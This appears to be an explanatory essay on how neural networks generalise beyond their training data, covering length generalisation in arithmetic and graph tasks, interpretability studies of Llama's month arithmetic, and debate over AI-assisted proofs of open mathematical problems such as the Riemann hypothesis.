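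The networks that encoded the ellipse made better long-range predictions, because using more positions made them less sensitive to noise. Both descriptions are correct for undisturbed orbits, so we can't tell from accurate predictions which one a network uses. The two would give different predictions if, say, a spacecraft fired its engine halfway through an orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based networks would do better in radically new situations. Their experiments show that structure affects which description a network learns, but not whether the Newtonian one extrapolates better.

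They also strengthen a possible reply to Vafa and colleagues, which is that a network may encode a correct law that the inductive bias probe does not detect. Fine-tuning trains the network to produce a new output, and gradient descent may fit the examples without connecting that output to the law. Even the networks with 100 positions contained fairly good information about the force. The reply is less convincing for the original network, which had a poor map of space, but it could still be right for others.

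Vafa and colleagues chose their method partly because probes of internal values have the opposite weakness. A probe can find a quantity that the network does not use. Three successive positions are enough to calculate the force, so a probe might find it even in a network that predicts by continuing an ellipse. An activation intervention, in which researchers change the internal values that encode the force, would be a stronger test. If the predicted path then bent as Newton's laws require, that would be evidence that the network uses the force to make its predictions.

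## Longer sums and larger graphs: what the network computes inside

Someone who learns to add three-digit numbers on paper can use the same method on thirty-digit numbers. To test whether a network has learned such a method, researchers train it on short inputs and test it on longer ones. Success on the longer inputs is called length generalisation. If every training number has at most 16 digits, a 32-digit number is outside the support, because the training distribution cannot produce it, and it is also outside the hull and the box. If we pad the shorter numbers with zeros, the 17th digit is 0 in every training example, and Marcus's copying network failed on that kind of digit.

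### One rule for every column

To add 478 and 356, we start in the right-hand column, where 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the next, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the last, 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 834. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, and all of them occur in two-digit sums. A learner that handles these 200 cases correctly in every column can add numbers of any length.

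The column rule is a mechanism in the causal sense because it stays the same when the length changes. Wei (2026) defines "causal generalization" this way in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, treating length as the environment that varies.

However, a network can get short sums right without learning the rule. Suppose it works out each carry by looking only at the 16 columns to its right. It gets every 16-digit sum right but fails when adding 1 to a row of twenty 9s, because the carry has to travel more than 16 columns. A random test would almost never reveal the problem, because a carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9. This is true of 10 of the 100 possible pairs, so the chance of 16 such columns in a row is one in 10¹⁶.

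### Building the minimum into a graph network

Many algorithms repeat one small step in the same way. Xu and colleagues studied a standard example, finding the shortest route through a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. Suppose the nodes are towns and the roads between them are A–B (4 km), A–C (1 km), C–B (2 km) and B–D (5 km). The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds every town's distance from A by repeating the update

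d(u) ← the minimum, over neighbours v, of d(v) + w(v, u)

where d is the shortest distance found so far and w is the length of the road. Each town also counts as its own neighbour, at distance 0.

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | unknown |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

A graph neural network has a similar structure. It keeps a list of numbers for each node, and in each round it applies the same small feedforward network to every pair of neighbours and combines the results at each node. Because it reuses the same weights everywhere, it can run on a graph of any size. Designers usually add the results, so the small network must learn a nonlinear function whose outputs behave like a minimum when summed. If the designer replaces the sum with a minimum, the small network only has to learn d(v) + w(v, u). A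 ReLU network can continue this weighted sum correctly outside the training data because such networks extend in straight lines.

Xu and colleagues hypothesize that a network extrapolates well if its architecture or its inputs already contain the nonlinear parts of the task, which they call linear algorithmic alignment. They tested this on graphs with sizes, structures and edge lengths that were missing from training. Networks with a minimum operation built in had much lower errors on these graphs than networks that used sums. The design mattered less on graphs like those in training, because a small network can approximate a nonlinear function well enough within the training range.

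They also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simpler task, finding the largest number of edges at any node. Under the same infinite-width assumptions as their earlier theorems, a network that takes a maximum over the nodes learns this task exactly if the training graphs are varied enough. In experiments, networks trained on general graphs or trees did well on new graphs, while those trained only on cycles or ladders, where the largest number of edges never changes, did worse. Networks trained on complete graphs, which join every pair of nodes, also did well, even though these graphs do not meet the theorem's condition because all their nodes have the same number of edges. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

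For shortest paths, errors were highest when the training graphs had very few or very many edges. Xu and colleagues suggest that these graphs allow degenerate solutions. In a graph with very few edges, for example, there may be only one route to each node, so a network can fit the data without comparing routes.

Researchers can also put the nonlinear part into the inputs. To predict how bodies move under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave one network the masses, positions and velocities. For another, they also calculated the mass of each neighbouring body times its displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. The new features add no information, but they make the change in velocity a weighted sum, and the second network did better on unfamiliar masses and distances. Apart from a constant, these features are Newton's law of gravity, so the researchers had supplied the form of the law and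 the network only had to fit the rest, as with the exponents of Kepler's third law.

### Positions a transformer has never seen

Transformers have no such minimum or column rule built in. At each position in a sequence, they use attention to take a weighted average of information from other positions. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues tested 20,910 models, including transformers, on inputs longer than those in training. They sorted the tasks by the type of memory needed to solve them. On the more demanding tasks, only networks with an added memory, such as a stack, could handle longer inputs.

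One source of trouble is the way a transformer keeps track of order. Attention weights depend on what the tokens (the items in the sequence) contain, so designers usually add a positional encoding, which supplies information about where each token is. If every position has its own separate encoding, position 17 is completely new to a network trained on 16 tokens. Other encodings follow a formula:

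- Sinusoidal encodings describe a position by the heights of many waves of different lengths.
- RoPE rotates a token's representation by angles proportional to its position, so that attention depends on the distance between two tokens.
- ALiBi reduces attention in proportion to distance.

Aguilar and colleagues describe all three as partial periodic feature maps, like the map from x to (sin x, cos x). The description fits the first two better, because ALiBi's penalty is linear. A periodic map places new positions among those seen in training only if training has covered the whole cycle. If a wave repeats every 10,000 positions, training on 100 tokens covers 1% of the cycle, and position 1,000 falls outside that part.

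Better encodings have helped somewhat. Wei reports that some methods extend the usable length to two or three times the training length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) finds that much larger factors remain hard to reach reliably, even with careful tuning. The paper avoids this difficulty on Sudoku puzzles by having the network regularly summarise its written reasoning. The total reasoning can then grow by orders of magnitude while each segment stays about as long as those in training.

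According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), model size and the number of training examples often do not determine whether a model succeeds on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

### How long the training examples must be

The length of the training examples can matter more than their number. Suppose the task is to decide whether a string contains at least six alternating blocks of a's and b's, as "aabababb" does. A string of five letters has at most five blocks, so the answer is always no. The answer would also always be no if the task required seven blocks, so no number of five-letter strings can show which of the two tasks the network should learn.

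*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies certain transformers that have no positional encodings and round every number to a fixed, finite set of values. It proves that there is a length C such that if two of these transformers give the same outputs for every string of up to C letters, they give the same outputs for strings of any length.

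The proof represents the comparison between the two transformers as a simple machine that reads a string letter by letter. The machine moves through a series of states and enters a final "disagree" state if the outputs ever differ. Once it leaves a state it cannot return, because these transformers can add information to their memory but not remove it. If the longest chain of states has C steps, two transformers that disagree on any string must disagree on some string of at most C letters.

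Training on strings of exactly this length would still be inefficient, because few random strings pass through the whole chain. With two equally likely letters and C = 10, as few as 1 in 1,024 strings of length 10 may do so. At length 20, at least 59% do. The theoretical limit on the error is proportional to

1 / (N × the share of strings that reach the end)

where N is the number of training strings. In this example, doubling the length of the strings therefore reduces the number needed by a factor of about 600.

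The theory assumes an idealised learner that picks at random among all the networks that fit the training data, so Henry and colleagues also ran experiments with ordinary training. The tasks were counting alternating blocks, checking whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared, and listing which letters had followed the current one earlier in the string. They kept only the networks that fitted the training data perfectly and tested them on strings five times as long. Harder versions of the tasks needed more and longer strings, but the size of the trained network made little difference. For the same total number of letters, a few long strings could give much better results than many short ones.

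These results count against distance as the main explanation, because the test strings were five times the training length for all the networks. Their results differed depending on whether the training strings were long enough to show everything the task involves. The directions condition for ReLU networks similarly concerns what the training data cover.

The theorem does not yet give a practical length for the training strings. C depends on constants that are enormous at the precision of ordinary training, and the theorem does not cover positional encodings, which most transformers have. The restriction to rounded numbers is also essential. Henry and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and colleagues that no general procedure can calculate a sufficient length for more precise transformers. The older RASP-L conjecture predicts that transformers can extend a task to longer inputs if a simple program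 in a special language can solve it. Henry and colleagues say its predictions have been very successful, but it does not give a training length.

### From 16 digits to a million

In a February 2026 paper, Wei reports far larger factors than any of these transformer results. Wei argues that any system that generalises to unlimited lengths must satisfy three "physical postulates": information travels at a finite speed, the same rule applies at every place and time, and small errors die out. These postulates lead to a design called SEAD, a row of cells in which a small network repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. After each step, SEAD rounds every cell to a definite symbol, and it stops when no cell changes.

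Wei trained SEAD on 16-digit binary numbers and tested it on numbers of up to a million digits. All its answers were correct. The table gives the number of steps it took before stopping.

| Digits | Random sums | A row of 1s plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,025 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 1,000,001 |

The number of steps depends on how far the carry travels. In the right-hand column of the table, the carry has to cross the whole number one cell at a time. In a random binary sum, each position passes on an incoming carry with probability ½, so the longest run of positions that would do so in a million-digit sum is usually about 20.

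SEAD had 99 parameters for this task and trained in 24 seconds. Wei trained it on the correct next state of every cell under the known rule, rather than on sums and their answers, so the network had to learn only a small table. A binary column has two digits and a carry, which makes eight cases. Once SEAD gets all eight right, the rounding ensures that it makes no errors at any length, apart from hardware faults. The million-digit test confirms that the program runs as designed, but it adds little evidence about learning.

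The result fits the representational account well. A million-digit number is far outside the support of the training data, but each small group of neighbouring cells matches a group seen in training. SEAD also meets Rocha and colleagues' criterion of exactness at inference, as a hand-written adding program would.

Two other tests have similar limits. In the parity test, the network must report at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. SEAD scored 100% at every length, but only ten test strings had 100,000 digits and only one had a million. The other test used Rule 110, a simple cell-updating rule that can in principle carry out any computation. Wei measured accuracy one step at a time, on rows of up to 1,000 cells. Perfect single steps imply perfect long runs only if the network is right in all eight cases of that rule too.

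The experiments do not support the claim that the three postulates are necessary. Wei trained neither a transformer for comparison nor a version of SEAD with one postulate removed. Henry and colleagues' transformers broke the first postulate, because attention can connect distant positions in a single step. Some still handled strings five times as long as those in training. Wei acknowledges that discovering a rule from data is harder than learning one from its correct steps, and leaves discovery for future work.

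### Swapping values inside a network

With SEAD, we know what the network computes because its design and training specify each step. For an ordinary network, researchers have to find out by intervening on its activations. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they replace an internal value with the value it takes when the same network runs on a different input.

To interpret the result, researchers need a hypothesis about the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out the theory behind such tests. An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L if interventions on the two always correspond:

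τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's internal values into the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

A network can do modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero after reaching a fixed number, by representing numbers as angles. On a clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. At 30 degrees per hour, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. A network can add the angles by multiplying and adding their sines and cosines, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. Nanda and colleagues (2023), among others, found periodic representations of this kind in small transformers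 trained on modular addition.

Language models also represent months and weekdays in circles. A model asked "What is six months after August?" could therefore add angles on a circle of 12 months and get February directly. It could also calculate 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. An interchange intervention between two questions about months may not distinguish these algorithms, because both end with February. Moving the internal value into the sum "3 + 5 =" does distinguish them, because the model should then output 2 if it added angles and 14 if it calculated 8 + 6.

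### How Llama adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, performed this experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from 2024. They searched the model's internal values for a small set of directions that held the answer, then overwrote the values only along those directions. The important step took place in layer 18 of 32.

Moving values from questions about months into ordinary sums led the model to give the plain total, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The model never answered with a month. Moving values from sums into questions about months, weekdays or hours produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the rate was about the same as the model's accuracy without any intervention.

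Llama does use circles for the addition, but they represent ordinary decimal numbers. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The one that repeats every 10, for example, gives a number's last digit. Together, the positions on all six circles identify any whole number below 100, but 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle because all six periods divide 100 exactly. This probably contributes to the extra 100 in some of the answers.

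Feucht and colleagues confirmed the role of these circles in two ways. First, they located the circles using ordinary sums, then changed the model's position on them during questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers shifted towards the chosen number, although the change had to be ten times its natural size. Second, they identified 28 units in layer 18 that write to the circles, about 0.2% of the units in that part of the layer. Setting these 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the others reduced it only to 86%.

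The model also represents the 12 months as a circle, but it does not seem to use this circle for the addition. The circle appears early where the model reads the month's name. Where the model prepares its answer, a circle of months becomes reliably detectable only in layers 22 to 25, after the sum is complete. Inferring an algorithm from geometry alone is therefore risky, because a network may not use a representation even if its shape is ideal for the task.

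The study showed how accuracy changes as the total grows, but it did not test inputs known to be outside Llama's training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by how many times the total goes around the cycle.

| Task | Within one cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

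The interventions help to show where the model fails, which its final answers alone could not do. When Llama answered a question about months incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the internal value still produced the correct total (here 30) in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had done the addition correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

### Steering along a curve

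The circle of months and weekdays does matter later in the same model. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied Llama at layer 28, where it has converted the sum back into a day or month. They averaged the model's internal values for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced those values with points along a path from one answer to another, such as from Tuesday to Friday, following either the curve or a straight line.

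Along the curve, the most likely answer moved from Tuesday through Wednesday and Thursday to Friday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not adjacent. In some cases, near the middle of the line, the combined probability of unrelated words exceeded that of any single answer. For each path, the researchers added up the differences between the outputs along it and those the model gives without intervention.

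| Concept | Following the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight line works badly because it passes near the centre of the circle, where no day is much closer than any other. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between Tuesday and Friday is only 0.22 from the centre. That midpoint is inside the convex hull of the seven days, but the model rarely or never produces such values on its own. An activation intervention can therefore give a network internal values it doesn't normally produce, and the resulting behaviour may be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

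Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for internal values that would produce the natural sequence of outputs. The paths they found were closer to the curve than to the straight line. In a small video network that predicts the position of a car in a valley, following the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while following the straight line produced blurred images in which the car's position was unclear.

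All of these paths ran between answers or positions that the researchers had already observed. The experiment closest to a test on new inputs placed ordinary words at random on a 5 × 5 grid. Llama received a long list of words from a random walk between neighbouring squares and had to continue it. The model's internal values came to form a curved sheet that matched the grid, and moving along one direction of the sheet changed the row without changing the column. A useful geometry can therefore form for an arrangement that was not in the training data, but the experiment does not show that the model can extrapolate, because the researchers fitted the sheet to squares the walk had visited and never moved beyond the sheet's edges.

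### Explanations that may not extend

Explanations of what a network computes inside may also fail to extrapolate. Geiger and colleagues ask what happens if a variable found inside a network exists only for the narrow set of inputs used to find it. They illustrate this with a task in which a child sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm is to judge each pair separately and then compare the judgements. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces, we might conclude that the child uses this algorithm and predict success with arrows too. If the child then fails with arrows, whatever we identified was at most a judgement of sameness for shapes and faces.

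More powerful search methods make this worse, because they can overfit. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the translation τ can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network that gives the right answers counts as implementing any algorithm that gives the same answers. Geiger and colleagues still accept such a match as an implementation, since it correctly predicts the effects of the interventions it covers, but they argue that it explains behaviour on new inputs only if the translation reflects how the network handles information. Many researchers therefore allow only simple translations, such as rotations of a layer's values. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found this way helped predict whether a model would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a question, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

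Feucht and colleagues' explanation passes a modest version of this test. The circles they found with ordinary sums also worked for months, and the 28 units mattered for wordings not used to find them. A harder test would use inputs that differ from the original ones in a way that matters for the algorithm. For example, in the network that uses only the previous 16 columns, changing an internal carry on a 16-digit sum would alter the next digits exactly as the column rule predicts, so the rule would look like a correct explanation. To discover that the network doesn't follow the rule, researchers would have to repeat the intervention on longer sums, changing a carry at the right-hand end of a row of twenty 9s and checking whether the digits at the other end changed too.

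## Language models on problems nobody had solved

An open problem in mathematics has no known solution, so a language model that solves one cannot have copied the solution from its training text. According to a popular argument, language models should not be able to solve such problems, because their outputs stay inside the "convex hull" of human writing and so can only recombine what people have already written.

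Published versions tend to be less geometric. In *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, the geophysicists Jean-Louis Le Mouël, Vincent Courtillot and their co-authors attribute the success of deep learning to "geometric interpolation and optimization" and say that it bypasses causal explanation. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) accepts that language models can find patterns and prove theorems, but calls them "structurally incapable" of the leap to a new hypothesis.

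### Points, coordinates and averages

Defining a convex hull requires a set of points, coordinates that turn each point into a list of numbers, and a meaning for the average of two points. People who make the popular argument specify none of these, but whether it is true depends on what they choose.

Suppose the coordinates record which word appears at each position in a text. Each position has one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the word that appears there and a 0 for all the others. An average of different texts contains fractions wherever the texts differ, but a real text contains only 0s and 1s, so no text is an average of other texts. Every new sentence is therefore outside the hull, and the claim that a model cannot produce anything outside the hull is false for any model that has written an original sentence.

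Suppose instead that the coordinates record only each word's share of the text. If every word appears in the training data as a text on its own, as in a list of dictionary headwords, then any text is an average of those one-word texts, weighted by word share. The claim is then true of every model, but only because no text made of familiar words can be outside the region the training texts span. These coordinates ignore word order, so a proof of a famous theorem is at the same point as the same words in alphabetical order.

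In a model's internal representation, whether a new text falls inside the convex hull of the training texts depends mostly on the number of dimensions. If texts followed a Gaussian distribution in a layer of 4,096 values, a common size, the threshold from Bonnet and colleagues implies that the hull would contain most new texts only after about 10⁸⁸⁹ training texts. If someone compressed the representation to eight numbers, as Bonnasse-Gahot did with image classifiers, almost every new text would probably fall inside the hull.

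Averaging texts is also a problem. The midpoint between "prices rose" and "prices fell" is "prices" followed by an equal mixture of "rose" and "fell". A language model can output this mixture by giving each word a 50% probability, and all such outputs lie in the convex hull of the vocabulary. But the program that runs the model then picks one word, and thousands of these picks produce a text that is not an average of other texts.

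Every theorem already follows from the axioms, as the neuroscientist Tony Zador points out in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. A limit based on logic instead of averages, under which a model can only reach what follows from known facts by known steps, would therefore exclude no proof. It would also apply equally to human mathematicians.

Testing the claim requires a definition of "outside the training data". It could mean a result nobody knew, a method nobody had used, or a concept nobody had formed. The mathematics of 2026 settles the question for results but is less clear about methods and concepts.

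### Thirty-two problems in six months

The best-known of the new results is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum is finite when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is exactly ½. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the function is closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, while the standard approximation gives 78,628. Riemann's hypothesis implies that this difference is at most about 550, and it gives similar limits for larger numbers.

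On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis from joint work with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

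Yates had pointed out that after a Lean check, people must still confirm that the theorem in the code is the right one. The communities therefore used two independent tools to compare that theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

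Claude had no earlier proof to copy, so a language model's outputs are not limited to known results. Checking the proof matters because any model can easily produce a new argument that is wrong.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so it is not reasonable to suspect that AI companies had only found a problem that happened to suit their models. He says that suspicion was reasonable about earlier results. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

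*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This counts against the suspicion some people had that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. Some counterexamples can be found by simple search. Christian Goldbach conjectured that every odd number above 1 is either a prime or a prime plus twice a square, and 5,777 disproves this. A computer can find that number by trying one after another, but a search of this kind cannot prove a statement about infinitely many numbers.

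Counterexamples made up about the same share of the 372 results OpenAI released in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78, or 21%, though some of these are probably in djbinder's count too. It reports that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so roughly nine out of ten attempts produced no result.

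### Known parts in new combinations

It is harder to say whether the proofs contain new methods, partly because people have not yet fully understood them. McBurnett (2026) writes in *After the heroes* that no human has read the whole Riemann proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians have so far found familiar ideas in the proof. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov, which settled an analogous problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on repeated zeros, which have no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Ideas from a simpler, related problem led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √X links for a sum over the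 numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand. Alpöge expected the length of the chain to astonish other mathematicians.

Zador tried to measure how widely the Riemann proof draws on existing mathematics. With Claude's help, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs, two by AI and three by humans, into 35 fields. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. But the proof is 17 million lines long, which gives it more opportunities to touch other fields, and the steps were sorted automatically by the names of files and results. Zador adds that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell.

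According to Zador, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. On that view, a solution that recombines existing mathematics can still be a breakthrough.

Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick in two of OpenAI's solutions. The trick replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in changing systems. Sauer had used it in unexpected places before, but the two problems were about as different as problems can be, and Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also describes "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers.

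In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit experiments, considers this real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force. Mullainathan also says that the AI was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

### Why a proof is not a single prediction

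A proof can be unlike anything in the training data even if each step is of a familiar kind, just as a 32-digit sum contains only familiar columns. But a column of digits has one correct result, while a proof has many possible next steps at each point. With ten options at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any computer to try. The model therefore has to judge which steps look promising on a problem nobody has solved, and that judgement is itself a prediction about something new.

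The judgement doesn't have to be very accurate if something can check the results. Suppose a proof depends on a lemma, an intermediate result, and each attempt to prove it has a 1% chance of success. Then 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a proof-checking program can identify. Without checking, even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 0.004% chance of getting 1,000 steps right in a row.

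The AI results used a lot of computing. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model spent about three hours on each of the 372 results. OpenAI still had to withdraw three of the proofs and repair 14 others, and only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on another major problem and built on earlier human research. Alpöge steered the Riemann proof towards the right approach, but also said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by McBurnett).

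The new proofs don't contradict the tanh network's failure to continue a sine wave, because that network had one attempt, no checker and no mathematician to guide it. We also can't judge from the proofs whether a language model's first guess about an unfamiliar problem is any good, since thousands of bad guesses may have come before a published proof.

The unsolved problems could be a better test of the geometric account. If position matters, a measure of distance from known mathematics, chosen before the attempt, should predict which of OpenAI's 4,000 problems produced results. To run this test, outsiders would need to know which problems the model failed on and how OpenAI presented them, but Leech and colleagues say that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

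Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case for the causal account, because the rules of logic a model can learn from solved problems also hold for unsolved ones. In science, by contrast, part of the problem is finding the rules.

### Models that know only the past

Past scientific discoveries allow a more controlled test, because researchers can try to keep them out of the training data. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Zhang, drawing on a report in *Nature*, describes two related experiments.

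Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on data from before 1900. Hla then described to the model phenomena that physicists could already observe at that time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy. The model once came close, answering that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who cannot tell acceleration from gravity, which helped lead Einstein to general relativity. In most cases the model failed, imitating the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

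The answer about pulses is weak evidence of discovery. Text from before 1900 already contained a version of the idea, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles about two centuries earlier. A model that gives many answers will also sometimes be close to the truth by chance.

Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine led work on the other model, Talkie-1930. According to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?*, it has 13 billion parameters, and the team trained it on English texts from before 1931. One measure they used was surprise, which is higher when the model gives a text a lower probability. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. If the model has no information from after 1930, descriptions of later events should have a higher surprise on average.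 The team also gave it programming tests, which are useful because modern programming languages did not exist in 1930, and compared it with a "modern twin".

Talkie-1930 cannot show whether a model could have discovered relativity, because Einstein published both the special and the general theory well before 1931. A later discovery, such as nuclear fission in 1938, would be a fairer test.

Later knowledge can also leak into the training data. Levine and colleagues found that their model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Zhang explains that historical documents are often misdated and that digitisation introduces errors. A scan of an old book may include a modern introduction. Any apparent discovery by such a model could therefore come from later text in its training data.

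Failures are also hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1900 than a modern model trains on, and both historical models are probably much weaker than today's leading ones. If a modern twin also fails to reason from the same observations, the historical model's failure may have little to do with its cutoff date.

### The leap to a new hypothesis

Zahavy argues that the problem is more fundamental than a lack of text, drawing on the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Suppose wheat turns yellow when it is short of nitrogen. Deduction uses this rule to predict that a particular plot short of nitrogen will have yellow leaves. Induction infers the rule from many such plots. Abduction starts with the yellow leaves and proposes an explanation, which might be a nitrogen shortage or something nobody has thought of before,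 such as a virus. Zahavy believes that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot do the creative kind of abduction, which proposes a new explanation.

The main example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory fit the observations closely. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. The only known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit rotates about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had attributed this to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A network trained on the observations would have had a loss close to zero, so gradient descent would have had almost no error to correct.

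Zahavy argues that a learning system designed to look for simpler theories, as Einstein did, might still have missed general relativity, because the theory looked simple only at the end. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields, and spent two years on a more complicated version. A system that looked for the simplest next improvement might instead have added Vulcan, a hypothetical planet, to explain Mercury's orbit.

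Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, and might even notice that Newton's mechanics conflicts with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, but could not choose the new assumptions itself. According to The Decoder's summary of Zahavy's explanation, Einstein chose them by imagining a person in free fall who no longer feels gravity. Zahavy thinks this sort of insight depends on having a body, and therefore suggests giving AI systems models of the physical world that can simulate such experiences.

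One possible reply is that Einstein did have an error to correct, because two successful theories contradicted each other, and a program can look for contradictions without new data. Mathematicians have no observations to fit, yet the AI proofs of 2026 contain intermediate ideas that nobody had supplied, such as the length of the chain of theta lifts. Someone or something had to propose these ideas before knowing whether they would work, which is at least similar to forming a hypothesis.

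Zahavy's appeal to bodily experience is less convincing. Every physicist before 1907 knew what falling felt like, but only Einstein arrived at general relativity. The thought experiment can also be described in a few sentences, as Hla did for Machina Mirabilis. That model's failure fits Zahavy's argument, but it would be just as likely if the model were too weak.

General relativity may also be an unusual case. *LLMs Can’t Jump and They Shouldn’t Have To*, a response to Zahavy, mentions germs and continental drift as other examples of unobserved causes that someone had to propose. In both cases there was plenty of evidence to explain, such as the matching fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic that continental drift accounts for. Even if a system that learns from data could not have invented general relativity, it might have proposed continental drift.

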